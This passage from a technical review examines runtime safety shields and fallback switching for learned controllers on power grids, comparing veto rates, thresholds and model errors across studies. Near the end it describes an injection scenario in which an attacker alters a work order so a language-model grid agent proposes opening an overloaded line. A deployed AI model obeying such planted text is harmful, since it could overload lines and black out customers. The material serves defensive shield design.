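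Damare and colleagues tested the design on RTDS, a simulator that power companies use to run detailed grid models in real time. To check whether the switch came unnecessarily early, they replaced the neural network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage, and ran it 100 times. The decision module switched at step 127.4 on average. Without it, the voltage would have broken the limit at step 130.2, about 9 milliseconds later, so the margin was small, at least for this one kind of fault.

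The trained network never triggered a switch in 100 ordinary runs on each of three microgrid configurations. It also brought the voltage to its target faster than the droop controller, in 68 milliseconds compared with 102 when the solar array was connected to the main grid. In ordinary conditions the safety layer therefore cost nothing in performance.

Those runs could not test the switch, so Damare and colleagues searched for small changes in the network's inputs that would make it output a dangerous action. Starting from 100,000 states, they found eight such cases for one configuration, six for another and five for the third. The network broke the voltage limit in all 19 cases when it ran alone and in none when it ran with the decision module.

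The proof assumes that the equations describe the microgrid exactly. Damare and colleagues derived their equations from a simplified model whose voltages differed from those in RTDS by 0.04% to 0.12% on average. A successor, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025), extends the method to approximate equations with a known error bound. It also covers systems that switch between modes, as a battery does when it goes from charging to discharging.

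The microgrid design uses an analytic certificate, whereas grid shields use simulation. Engineers do the difficult analysis in advance, so the decision module only evaluates a polynomial every 3.2 milliseconds. Each check covers all later times, while a one-step power flow covers five minutes. But the certificate applies to only one baseline controller and one set of equations, and every topology action on a transmission grid changes the equations. A power-flow solver can handle the new layout directly.

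Certificates and similar proofs also tend to rely on approximations that err on the safe side, so they miss some recoverable states and the decision module switches when it does not need to. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce these needless switches while the system is running. After each switch, their program analyses the state that the rejected action would have led to. If it can prove that the baseline controller would have been safe there, it adds that state to the set of recoverable states and allows the action next time. Otherwise it looks for a short sequence of actions that leads back into the set, and adds this sequence to the baseline controller.

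### Handing control back

Once the fallback is in charge, a designer has to decide how long it stays there.

| Rule | How long the fallback acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-step veto | Until the next decision | Agent and fallback can undo each other's work |
| Lasting switch | From the first failed proposal onwards | One bad proposal ends the agent's use |
| Return after a margin | Until the system is clearly away from danger | The margin needs tuning |

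Traditional simplex designs use a lasting switch, which suits an aircraft that needs to land safely after a software fault. A grid agent makes hundreds of decisions a week, and a lasting switch would lose the agent's benefits after a single mistake. Grid shields mostly use the one-step veto, which keeps the agent in use but can cause rapid switching between the agent and the fallback.

In the three-bus network at 156 megawatts, with a fallback that keeps 30 megawatts of generation running at bus 3, the agent lowers the generation at bus 3 by 15 megawatts per step because power from bus 1 is cheaper. Its first reduction passes the check, with a loading of 0.94. The next would produce a loading of 1.04, so the shield rejects it, and the fallback raises generation to 30 megawatts again. The loading falls to 0.84, the agent resumes, and the cycle repeats every ten minutes. No line is overloaded,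 but the generator keeps ramping up and down. With topology actions, every reversal would also start a new cooldown.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Phan and colleagues propose two versions. The simpler one returns control when the system is more than a set distance from any state in which the decision module would switch to the fallback again. On a grid, the shield might take control when the predicted loading exceeds 1 and return it when the loading falls below 0.85.

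That rule would not stop the cycle in the example, because the fallback brings the present loading down to 0.84 and it is the agent's next action that causes the problem. Phan and colleagues' other version would stop it. It simulates the agent in control for T steps and returns control only if none of the agent's actions would trigger a switch. With T = 2, the simulation would include the rejected reduction, so the fallback would stay in charge until demand fell to 150 megawatts, when the agent's plan no longer causes an overload. This version depends on the forecast for those steps, so a designer could add a minimum time between switches in case the forecast is wrong.

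Phan and colleagues state that the return rule does not affect safety, because the decision module continues to test every action after control returns. This is true if the module tests for recoverability. But a one-step check that ignores cooldowns can let repeated switching use up actions the fallback will need, so the return rule does affect safety in that case.

An agent that returns unchanged is likely to make the same mistake in the same state. Phan and colleagues therefore keep training it while the baseline controller is in charge. The agent continues to propose actions, a simulator works out what each would have done, and the agent is penalized heavily for any that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set. Damare and colleagues tried this kind of retraining on their 19 cases. With m = 2, the droop controller kept control for 7 or 8 periods on average, and the retrained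 networks still failed in some cases. With m = 3 or 4, it kept control for 11 to 19 periods, which gave the networks more time to learn, and they did not fail in any case after retraining.

How an agent is trained also affects how often it proposes unrecoverable actions. In a test on balancing an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some agents only on the safe actions that replaced their own, and penalised others for each unrecoverable proposal. Over 1,000 starting states, the first group made an unrecoverable proposal every time, while the penalised agents made none. The result supports Alshiekh and colleagues' warning about shields that correct an agent without punishing it.

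### Activation thresholds

An activation threshold also switches control, but it applies before the agent acts. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* sets the threshold at 0.9, while de Jong and colleagues' rule-based agents use 0.97.

An activation threshold reverses the division of work in a simplex architecture. The simplex design runs the advanced controller while the system is far from danger and replaces it when danger is near. With an activation threshold, the agent stays inactive while the grid is quiet and acts only when the grid is close to its limits. This saves a great deal of computing and makes sense if doing nothing is good enough on a quiet grid, but the agent then starts work when fewer remedies remain.

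The threshold can determine whether a slow remedy works. Suppose demand in the three-bus network rises by 3 megawatts per step, from 135 to 156, and then stays there. The generator at bus 3 can add 2 megawatts per step and starts once the loading of line 1-3 exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold | Demand when the generator starts | Loading when demand reaches 156 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 138 MW | 0.96 |
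| 0.97 | 147 MW | 1.00 |
| 1 | 153 MW | 1.03, and the line disconnects one step later |

A threshold of 0.97 is just low enough here, and would be too high if demand climbed faster or the generator ramped more slowly. Topology actions take effect within one step, so an agent that relies on them can use a higher threshold than one that relies on redispatch. But with a lower threshold, the agent runs more often and has more opportunities to make an unnecessary change.

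An activation threshold also leaves the agent only a narrow range of loading in which to act before an emergency fallback takes over. De Jong and colleagues' hybrid agents hand over to a greedy or N-1 rule when the loading reaches 1. With an activation threshold of 0.97, the neural network would be in charge only while demand on the three-bus network was between 145.5 and 150 megawatts. At 3 megawatts per step, demand passes through that range in less than ten minutes.

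Switching back and forth across an activation threshold does little harm in itself, since the grid keeps the agent's last layout while the agent is inactive. Controllers that also restore the original layout in quiet periods are riskier, because they may bring back the overload the agent has just removed. Lehna and colleagues' agent restores the layout only when every loading is below 0.8. If the agent acts above 0.9, the controller changes nothing when the highest loading is between 0.8 and 0.9, which is a form of hysteresis.

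### Checking the baseline at run time

It is often too difficult to prove in advance that a baseline controller is safe. If a system's equations and limits are linear, standard methods can produce both a baseline controller and its switching rule. Mehmood and colleagues note that no such direct method exists for nonlinear systems. Their Black-Box Simplex architecture skips the advance proof and instead checks the baseline controller's plan while the system is running.

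At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command. The baseline controller then writes a plan that starts with this command and continues with commands that should keep the system safe. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the system has uncertain disturbances, the module computes every state that the plan could lead to. A plan is "permanently safe" if the system stays within its limits during the plan and would stay within them if the last command were repeated forever. If the new plan is permanently safe, the decision module stores it and carries out its first command. Otherwise, it discards the new plan and carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

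The proof is again by induction. The system must start with a permanently safe plan in storage. The decision module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, and what remains of such a plan after its first command is still permanently safe. The system therefore always has a safe plan, even if both controllers are faulty. If the check takes too long, the decision module can abandon it and use the stored plan. This would also cover solver crashes like those in Ruddick and colleagues' house trial, because the system keeps the old plan when a check returns no answer.

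In the three-bus example, the stored plan might be to leave every line closed when the agent proposes opening line 1-2. Because of the cooldown, the best plan the baseline controller can add is to wait three steps and then close the line. If the forecasts include the rise to 105 megawatts, line 1-3 disconnects at minute 20 in the simulation, so the decision module rejects the plan and line 1-2 stays closed. The baseline controller does not need to be proven safe beforehand, because the decision module tests its plan.

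A decision module could be safe by rejecting every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove a result about performance. They show that every command from the agent takes effect if the agent's commands are always recoverable, the baseline controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. A weak baseline controller reduces performance but not safety, because it fails to find plans that would allow good actions.

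The requirement that a plan stay safe forever is difficult to meet on a power grid. Mehmood and colleagues use geometric arguments for their examples, robots and F-16 aircraft, but a grid has no resting state in which a plan could end. A grid operator could use a plan that is safe for the next few hours and replace it regularly, but the induction would then depend on finding a new plan before the old one runs out.

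### Switching on the agent's uncertainty

The rules so far depend on the state of the grid. Zhang's controller for distribution grids instead switches on the agent's uncertainty, so it can hand over control in unfamiliar conditions before any limit is close. The agent contains several neural networks, called critics, that each predict the total future reward of an action. Each critic gives a probability distribution instead of a single number, and runs several times with random parts of the network switched off. The result is a set of B distributions, P₁ to P_B. If the critics have seen similar conditions in training, these should agree. The uncertainty score measures how far they lie from their average P*:

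EU = (1/B) Σ W(P_b, P*)²

where W is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If each distribution were a single number, the score would be the ordinary variance. Predictions of −16, −17 and −18 would give a score of 0.67, while −10, −17 and −24 would give 32.7.

The switching rule is simple. If the score for the agent's proposed action is at or above a threshold τ, an optimiser chooses the action, and otherwise the agent's action goes ahead. To set τ, Zhang used separate calibration data:

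1. Run the agent and a near-ideal reference controller from the same states.
2. Keep the "critical" states, in which the agent does much worse than the reference on cost or on keeping within limits.
3. Calculate the uncertainty score in each critical state.
4. Choose the share ε of critical states that the switch may miss, and set τ so that this share of the scores lies below it.

With ε = 0.10, the optimiser takes over in about 90% of the critical calibration states. Zhang calibrates each trained agent separately because different agents' scores are not on a common scale.

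The main tests used a simulated European low-voltage network with 907 buses. The unfamiliar conditions included sudden rises in demand, failures of solar output, real consumption data from London households, and noisy or falsified measurements.

| Permitted misses (ε) | Test episodes in which the fallback ran | Excess limit violations removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 0.20 | 61.5% | 88.0% |

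The last column refers to the gap between the agent and the reference controller in critical states, measured by a combined penalty for voltage violations, overloads and failed power flows. At ε = 0.10, the fallback also removed 90.7% of the reward gap.

These figures depend on the optimiser as much as on the uncertainty score. If the optimiser removed the whole gap wherever it ran, picking 75.8% of episodes at random would remove about 75.8% of the violations. By this rough comparison, picking episodes by score removes 18 percentage points more of the violations than random picking at ε = 0.10, and 27 more at ε = 0.20. The percentages also count day-long episodes, so they do not measure the share of individual decisions the optimiser made.

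A comparison with standard methods for detecting unusual data provides better evidence for the score. A simpler method, which measures how common the data are, told unfamiliar episodes from familiar ones about as well as Zhang's score did. But Zhang's score was much better at identifying the episodes in which the agent performed badly. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, while those of the four standard methods ranged from −0.22 to −0.16. Its rank correlation with limit violations was 0.46, compared with 0.04 to 0.11 for the standard methods. Identifying poor performance is more useful for a switch, which should respond to harmful conditions and not to every unusual one.

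An uncertainty switch cannot replace a simulation check, because the critics may all agree on an action that overloads a line, and Zhang's rule would let it through. The rule also has no margin for returning control, so if the score hovers around τ, control could switch back and forth between an agent that plans for the whole day and an optimiser that plans one step at a time.

The rule also does not test whether the grid is still recoverable when the optimiser takes over. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this problem for robots that steer by camera. For example, a drone that lands whenever its vision fails may land on a road. The paper's controller plans two courses at every step, one for normal operation and one that reaches a safe place without the camera, and it avoids any action that would rule out the second.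 The method also calibrates the switch to the fallback so that, with a chosen probability, the robot stays within its limits for an entire run. This guarantee requires trial runs in the new conditions. A grid controller could apply the same principle by running the optimiser alongside the agent and rejecting any action that would leave the optimiser without a solution.

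## How often the check overrides the agent

The veto rate is the share of decision steps at which the shield overrides the agent. Two agents can each run a grid for a week without a blackout even though the shield accepted nearly all of one agent's proposals and replaced half of the other's. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* argues that developers should report both the collision rate and how often the fallback runs, because a robot that stays safe only by constantly stopping is not useful. Few grid studies publish such a figure, and those that do count different things.

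### Four counts

Each time step on a shielded grid ends in one of four ways:

1. The grid is below the activation threshold, so the controller does not consult the agent.
2. The agent makes a proposal and the check accepts it.
3. The check rejects the proposal, and a replacement passes.
4. The check rejects the proposal, and no available action passes, not even do-nothing.

Suppose a controller consults its agent at 200 of the 2,016 steps in a week. The check accepts 150 proposals, replaces 40 with actions that pass, and finds no acceptable action for the other 10. The veto rate is 25% of proposals, or about 2.5% of all steps. It falls to 20% of proposals if the study counts the last 10 cases as emergencies instead of vetoes.

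The activation threshold determines how far apart these figures are. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found thresholds from 0.6 to 1.0, averaging 0.93, with higher ones tending to be used for agents on larger grids. *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* (2024) reported how often its agent did nothing or switched a line, but only for steps at which the highest loading had reached the threshold. The share of line switches would have been lower over all steps. An agent is also consulted more often if it leaves the loading above the threshold, as the N-1 agent of de Jong and colleagues often did.

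The agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* simulates a ranked list of candidate actions in order until one brings the highest loading below 0.9, and does nothing if none does. It can reject hundreds of candidates in a single step. For agents that work this way, counting the steps at which the first choice failed would measure the quality of the neural network, but counting every rejection would mostly measure the length of the list.

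Few studies report the fourth count separately. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is not about grids, does so for a shield that learns its model of the environment from experience. The paper records how often an action meets the safety threshold and how often the shield uses a special rule because every action seems unsafe. The first version of the shield mostly used the special rule, so a high override rate at that stage reflected the shield's caution more than the agent's mistakes.

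### From error rates to a veto rate

Let u be the share of the agent's proposals that are truly unsafe, m the share of those that the check misses, and f the share of safe proposals that it wrongly rejects. The veto rate is

v = u(1 − m) + (1 − u)f

and unsafe proposals reach the grid at the rate u · m. *TwinGridShield* (2026), a study of a shield for language-model grid agents, measures m and f under the names "conditional unsafe acceptance" and "conditional false block".

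Suppose 10% of proposals are unsafe, the check misses 5% of those, and it wrongly rejects 8% of the safe ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 proposals.

| | Unsafe proposals | Safe proposals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 95 | 72 | 167 |
| Accepted | 5 | 828 | 833 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The check vetoes 16.7% of proposals, and 43% of those vetoes are false. It has cut unsafe actions from 10% of proposals to 0.5%, which still leaves one a week at 200 proposals a week. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that most limits on a power system must hold at every instant, so a low average is not enough.

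A veto rate alone does not reveal how good the agent is. If only 2% of an agent's proposals were unsafe, but the check wrongly rejected 15% of the safe ones, the veto rate would be 16.6%, almost the same as before. Even an agent that never proposed anything unsafe would have a veto rate of f. Someone who has measured m and f separately can solve for the agent's share of unsafe proposals:

u = (v − f) / (1 − m − f).

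The rate u · m also leaves out unsafe fallbacks, such as the do-nothing fallback in the three-bus network at 156 megawatts. If a share b of vetoes leads to a fallback that leaves the grid outside its limits, the total rate of unsafe outcomes is u · m + v · b. With b at 10%, the 167 vetoes in the example add about 17 unsafe outcomes to the 5 that the check missed.

The shield affects the intervention rate u, because replacing the agent's actions changes which states the agent reaches. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) therefore defines u over the states the agent visits with the shield on. Checking an unshielded agent's actions afterwards could give a very different rate, since that agent may reach states the shield would have avoided.

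### A grid study that counts vetoes

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, by Gitesh Malik, gives the most detailed veto counts for a transmission-grid agent. Malik trained agents on a 14-substation Grid2Op grid and ran them, without retraining, on a larger grid from a 2021 competition. The "flat" agent chooses grid actions directly. The "hierarchical" agent chooses a more abstract goal, and a lower layer checks the resulting action and carries it out. According to the appendix, the agents could only do nothing or disconnect one line, although the main text also lists reconnections, redispatch and substation changes.

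In the first test, Malik forced a line out of service and ran 20 episodes per controller. The second test used the larger grid without forced outages. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. The last column below shows the average number of vetoes divided by the average number of steps.

| Test and controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode | Vetoes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
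| Forced outage: flat, no shield | 50.35 | 1.21 | none | none |
| Forced outage: flat, shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 | 14.9% |
| Forced outage: hierarchical, shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13% |
| Larger grid: flat, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | none | none |
| Larger grid: shield with a random policy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 | 9.4% |
| Larger grid: hierarchical, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | none | none |
| Larger grid: hierarchical, shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 | 6.2% |

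Elsewhere, the paper gives 10.0 vetoes for the last controller, or 5% of steps. It does not explain the difference, which could come from separate runs.

Malik takes frequent vetoes to mean that the agent's choices fit the safety limits poorly, and rare vetoes to mean that the agent has learned safe behaviour. In the forced-outage test, the shield vetoed the flat agent about 472 times and the hierarchical agent 5 times, which seems to support this interpretation. The shield also helped the flat agent survive three times as long.

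But the same test contradicts the claim that the shield always keeps line loading within the limit, because the flat agent's peak loading still averaged 1.14 with the shield on. The one-step check does not predict forced outages, and blocking further actions does not remove the overloads they cause. Safety also depended on the agent's quality. In normal conditions on the small grid, a random policy with the shield lasted 102 steps on average, while the learned flat agent lasted 164 without a shield and 188 with one.

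The 23.6 vetoes may also overstate the number of separate mistakes. While a line remains overloaded, the check rejects every proposal that doesn't relieve it, so one outage can cause several vetoes in a row. Disconnecting another line rarely helps, and the agents may have had no other remedy. Some of these steps probably belong to the fourth count, but Malik does not separate them.

The paper describes the shield in two ways. In the main text, the limit is typically 1.0, and the shield replaces a vetoed action with the safe action closest to it. In the appendix, the limit is 0.98 and the replacement is always do-nothing. The two replacement rules usually agree for an agent that can only disconnect lines. The main text measures closeness by the number of changed controls, so do-nothing is one change away from a proposed disconnection and any other disconnection is two. The rules differ only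 when do-nothing fails the check, which is when the choice of fallback matters most.

The shield intervened only 5 times in 4,000 steps of the forced-outage test, so it can explain little of the hierarchical agent's success there. Malik did not run this agent without the shield in that test, so what the five vetoes prevented is unknown. On the larger grid, the shield lowered the hierarchical agent's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87, but the flat agent achieved 0.88 without any shield and also survived every step. These results suggest that the shield corrected a weakness of the hierarchical agent, but they are little evidence that the full system was better than the flat agent.

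The random policy's 18.8 vetoes are also hard to explain. The survey lists 36 substations for the larger grid, and Malik lists 59 lines. Keeping 36 substations connected takes at least 35 lines, so at most 24 can be out of service. A policy that chose at random from do-nothing and the 59 disconnections would try to disconnect a working line at least about 117 times in 200 steps. If nothing reconnected the lines, the shield would have to block more than 90 of those attempts. Either something reconnected the lines or the policy did not choose at random from these actions. Another passage describes this controller as the flat learned agent with a shield.

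The study also lacks a do-nothing agent for comparison. On a quiet grid, an agent that always proposed doing nothing would have no vetoes and a low peak loading. Malik does not report how often each agent proposed a change, so the hierarchical agent's low veto rate could partly reflect inactivity. The short episodes make this harder to rule out. They last 200 steps, or less than 17 hours, and the do-nothing agent usually lasted longer than that on the larger 2022 competition grid.

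### Comparing rates across studies

Other grid and energy studies use different units, as the table shows.

| Controller | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malik's shielded agents | Vetoes per step | 0.13% to 14.9% |
| de Jong and colleagues' network with a greedy fallback | Decisions by the fallback, estimated from running times | About 3% |
| Damare and colleagues' microgrid controller | Ordinary runs with a switch to the baseline | 0 of 300 |
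| Zhang's distribution-grid controller | Day-long episodes in which the optimiser ran | 61.5% or 75.8%, depending on the threshold |

These results cannot be used to rank the controllers, because Damare and colleagues used ordinary runs while Zhang deliberately tested unfamiliar conditions. Zhang's episodes have 24 hourly steps, so at the stricter setting the optimiser could have made anywhere from 3% to 76% of the decisions.

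Even with the same check and the same unit, the causes of overrides differ between controllers. In the house trial by Ruddick and colleagues, the safety layer ran nearly 829,440 times for each of the four controllers. The learning agent often triggered it by trying to charge the battery and the car at high power at once. Model predictive control triggered it unexpectedly often because it assumed that nearly empty batteries could still deliver power. The decision tree needed correction only during a rare half-hour of high household consumption. More corrections did not mean more danger, since the simple rule needed the most but exceeded the grid limit by less energy than the learning agent did.

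Reporting the reason for each override makes the override rate easier to interpret. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) does this for simulated diabetes treatment, using the same shield for every method. The paper's own method, MINT, had the highest total override rate, at 81.2% of steps. MINT's strategy was to stay close to a physiological limit, and in 67.5% of steps the shield kept it from crossing that limit. The shield blocked proposals that exceeded the available resources in only 13.7% of steps, compared with 50.6% and 59.1% for two other methods. MINT also kept blood sugar in the target range 91% of the time and never below it. A grid agent that runs lines close to their limits to save money could have a high override rate for the same reason.

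An agent can also be useful despite a high override rate. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) combines a learned policy with a fallback that reliably reaches its goal. In a test on swinging up a pendulum, a cautious version of the wrapper used the fallback for 99.5% of actions when the learned policy was poor and 88.3% when it was better. With the better policy, the combination had an average penalty of 215, compared with 341 for that policy alone and 373 for the fallback alone. The combination reached the goal in every run, while that policy alone did so in 77%.

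A low veto rate can mean that the agent is good, that it rarely acts, or that the check misses many unsafe actions. If the check in the earlier example missed half of the unsafe proposals instead of 5%, the veto rate would fall from 16.7% to 12.2%, which could look like an improvement, but unsafe actions that passed the check would rise from 0.5% to 5% of proposals. Telling these cases apart requires data on grid outcomes, such as overloads and lost supply.

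### How thresholds change the rate

A stricter loading limit catches more unsafe actions but also rejects more safe ones. Suppose lowering the limit from 1 to 0.95 reduces the share of unsafe actions missed from 5% to 1% and raises the share of safe actions vetoed from 8% to 20%. If 10% of proposals are unsafe, the veto rate rises from 16.7% to 27.9%. Per 1,000 proposals, the stricter limit blocks 4 more unsafe actions and 108 more safe ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the fallback and how stressed the grid is.

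Lowering the activation threshold can reduce the veto rate per proposal while raising the rate per time step. In the earlier example, the controller consulted its agent 200 times and the shield vetoed 50 proposals. With a lower threshold, the controller might consult the agent 500 times and the shield might veto only 60 proposals, because most of the additional decisions are easy. The rate per proposal would then fall from 25% to 12%, while the rate per time step would rise from 2.5% to 3%.

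The survey also found that some controllers compare the activation threshold with the present loading, while others compare it with the loading predicted if no action is taken. The second group can consult the agent before the present loading reaches the threshold, so the two groups' override rates per proposal are not directly comparable, even if they use the same threshold.

### When the shield is present in training

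An agent trained without a shield may learn to rely on actions that the shield will later block. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that adding a shield after training can reduce performance. Many such shields intervene only at the last moment, which can also make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region. Malik's design uses the shield only at run time, so its veto rates come from agents that could not adapt to the shield during training.

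Training with the shield can lower u, the share of unsafe proposals, if each correction carries a penalty for the agent. In the drone experiments in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), increasing this penalty a hundredfold reduced violations during training from 11.9% to 2.7%. The drone's control signals also became much smoother. The final reward was highest at a medium penalty, although the differences were small. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) found a clearer trade-off on a simulated running robot, where larger penalties made the trained agent safer but lowered its reward.

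Correcting the agent too often can disrupt learning. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), a language model periodically modifies the actions of a learning agent that switches parts of an energy network. Very frequent changes caused oscillation and short episodes. An interval of 200 worked best, while intervals of 800 to 1,000 left poor behaviour uncorrected for too long. Changing the shield can also set the agent back. In the adaptive shielding study, reward dropped after the shield's first update, at about episode 1,000, and recovered as the agent adapted. The veto rate is therefore likely to change when a developer updates a grid shield, even if the agent stays the same.

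Switching off the safety layer after training shows how much the agent has learned for itself. Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022) did this with a simulated household that had solar power and two batteries, in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*. The batteries always had to hold enough energy to run the house for an hour without the grid. During training, the safety layer moved each unsafe action to the nearest safe one, and the agent was penalized according to the size of the correction. A comparison agent was penalized for breaking the reserve rule, but its safety layer did not enforce that rule.

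Over 50 simulated days, the first agent kept to the rule as long as the full layer was on. When Eichelbeck and colleagues stopped enforcing the reserve, its largest shortfall was 0.40 kilowatt-hours, compared with 0.67 for the other agent. Its daily cost was about 6% higher. Training with the full layer had made the agent more cautious, but it still needed that layer to keep to the rule.

A more recent experiment had a better result without the shield. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, trained an agent to control capacitors and batteries on a 13-node distribution grid. A power-flow simulation previewed each proposal during training. If any voltage would leave the permitted range, a program that imitates a human operator tried to correct the action, first with capacitors and then with the batteries. The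 agent learned from both versions. The training method kept the reward for the rejected action below that for the corrected one by at least a fixed amount Δ:

r(rejected) ≤ r(corrected) − Δ.

The agent thus received a comparison between its mistake and a better action. A second mechanism raised the penalty for voltage violations if they persisted. Akter and Nazaripouya then tested the agent for 50 simulated days with the corrections off. It had no voltage violations, while four comparison agents had violations in 0.36% to 2.82% of voltage readings. The best of the four had also trained with corrections but without the adjustable penalty, so corrections alone do not explain the result.

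The agent's largest voltage deviation was 4.89% of the nominal value, just inside the 5% limit, so slightly different conditions could have produced violations. Akter and Nazaripouya also caution that the low violation rates during training are for the corrected actions, and do not by themselves show that the agent is safe without correction.

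## How errors in the simulator reach the real grid

A shield tests each action on a simulated grid, and differences between that grid and the real one cause two kinds of mistake. In an unsafe acceptance, the shield allows an action that breaks a limit on the real grid. In a false veto, it blocks a safe action and gives the decision to the fallback controller, which may choose a worse one.

### Where the errors come from

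A power-flow simulation needs demand figures, switch positions, line data, a list of limits and a way to solve the equations, and any of these can be wrong. The examples in the table mostly use the three-bus network, where line 1-3 can carry 100 megawatts and the other two lines can carry 60 megawatts each.

| Source of error | Unsafe action that passes | Safe action that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast or measurement | Opening line 1-2 at a forecast 95 MW, when demand will be 105 | The same action at a forecast 105 MW, when demand will be 95 |
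| Switch positions | Opening line 1-3 at 50 MW, when line 2-3 is out of service but the model shows it closed | Raising the transfer to 110 MW, when the model wrongly shows line 1-2 open |
| Line ratings | Raising the transfer to 135 MW, when line 1-3 can really carry only 80 | The same action, when the model lists 80 MW and the line can carry 100 |
| DC approximation | An action with a predicted loading of 0.97, when low voltage raises the true figure above 1 | An action with a predicted loading of 1.02, when high voltage lowers the true figure below 1 |
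| Missing voltage or stability limits | Any action that breaks the missing limit | None |
| Solver failure | An outage with the result "not a number", which the code treats as no overload | A workable layout for which the solver finds no solution |

An error in demand changes the predicted loading roughly in proportion, so a small error matters only near the limit, but an error in a single switch position can change the whole result. In the second row, the check predicts a loading of 0.83 on the path through bus 2, well within the limit, but that path is already broken, and opening line 1-3 blacks out the town. Lowering the loading limit to 0.9 would not have prevented the blackout.

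Control rooms reduce measurement errors with a state estimator, a program that finds the voltages and flows that best fit the measurements and the grid model. If the model is wrong about which lines are in service, the measurements may fit it so badly that the estimator finds no solution. This failure reveals the problem but leaves the shield without a starting state. If the shield keeps using the last good estimate, it may be testing actions on a grid state that is out of date.

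Line ratings depend on the weather, because a line cools less on a hot, still day than on a cool, windy one. They are also valid only if nothing has grown into the space below the line.

A missing limit can make the shield accept an unsafe action but never reject a safe one. A DC power-flow check cannot test voltages, and an AC check detects a bad voltage only if the shield compares it with a limit. Neither check covers the seconds after a switching action, when voltages and generator speeds swing before they settle.

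A solver failure ends the scenario in Grid2Op, so rejecting an action that would cause one is correct under the benchmark's rules. Lehna and colleagues note in their study of target layouts that these failures sometimes occur when the grid is far from its original layout. A real grid might run normally in some of those layouts, but an agent trained in Grid2Op would still learn to avoid them.

### Predicted and actual steps in Grid2Op

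Grid2Op agents face only some of these errors. They usually receive exact measurements and switch positions, and the simulator uses the same line ratings as the grid it predicts. The remaining differences come mainly from forecasts, unexpected line losses and the solver's starting point. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a shield would work with an outdated switch position or a wrong rating.

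Lehna and colleagues say the one-step prediction has some error but give no figure. Developers can measure it by comparing each predicted ρₘₐₓ with the value that follows. The share of accepted actions that lead to an overload is more useful than the average difference, because a 2% error is harmless at a loading of 0.7 but can conceal an overload at 0.99. Damare and colleagues made a similar comparison between the two models of their microgrid.

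Longer plans add another error because, according to Grid2Op's documentation, batteries do not lose charge in the simulator that get_simulator returns. Suppose the three-bus network carries 156 megawatts and a battery at bus 3 can deliver 30 megawatts but holds only 10 megawatt-hours. If a plan relies on the battery for an hour, the simulated loading is 0.84 at every step. On the real grid, the battery is empty after 20 minutes, the loading returns to 1.04, and line 1-3 disconnects soon afterwards. A shield that uses get_simulator for plans of several steps has to track the battery's charge itself.

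### A shield for a language-model agent

*TwinGridShield*, by Md Fazley Rafy of West Virginia University, measures how often a check fails when its model is wrong. The shield is for language-model agents that send commands to a grid. An attacker might alter a work order to tell the agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The command would be correctly written but would overload another line. Rafy assumes that the attacker can influence any text the agent reads but cannot directly access the grid controls.

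The agent has no access to the controls either. It can only propose one of four typed commands:

- redispatch, with a generator and an output in megawatts
- open a line, with the line's number
- cut demand, with a bus and a fraction
- do nothing

The shield first checks that the command is well formed, with an existing target and values in range. It then applies the command to a copy of the grid, the "network twin", and solves the DC equations. The safe set S contains the states in which the network is connected and solvable, every line and generator is within its limits, and the cuts in demand stay within two budgets, one for all customers and one for critical ones.

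Let x be the present state, a the command and f̂(x, a) the state that the twin predicts. The release rule is

G(x, a) = 1 if a is well formed and f̂(x, a) is in S, and G(x, a) = 0 otherwise.

The shield releases the command only if G is 1. Otherwise it withholds the command, lists the limits that the command would have broken, and refers the decision to a human operator or a separately certified controller. It also logs every decision. Each log entry includes a digest of the previous one, so later changes to the log can be detected.

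Rafy proves a proposition about this rule. It has three assumptions:

1. Every request to the controls passes through G.
2. The controls carry out only released commands.
3. The twin exactly predicts every quantity that S uses.

Under these assumptions, no released command leads to a state outside S. A command is released only if its predicted state is in S, and the third assumption makes the predicted and actual states the same. The first two assumptions rule out any other way for a command to reach the controls.

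The first two assumptions concern software, and engineers can largely enforce them through access rights. The third concerns the physical grid, and no real model meets it exactly. The proposition also covers only released commands, not what happens after a rejection. In the three-bus network at 156 megawatts, line 1-3 is overloaded, so the present grid is outside S and the rule rejects even a proposal to do nothing. That rejection leaves the overload in place. The operator or certified controller then has to relieve it, and the proposition gives no assurance about either.

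### A test with a perfect model

Rafy tested the shield on a standard network of 14 buses, 5 generators and 20 lines, using randomly generated commands instead of proposals from a language model. Each command had an 84% chance of being unsafe in the 500 trials that represented an attack, and a 6% chance in the 500 ordinary trials.

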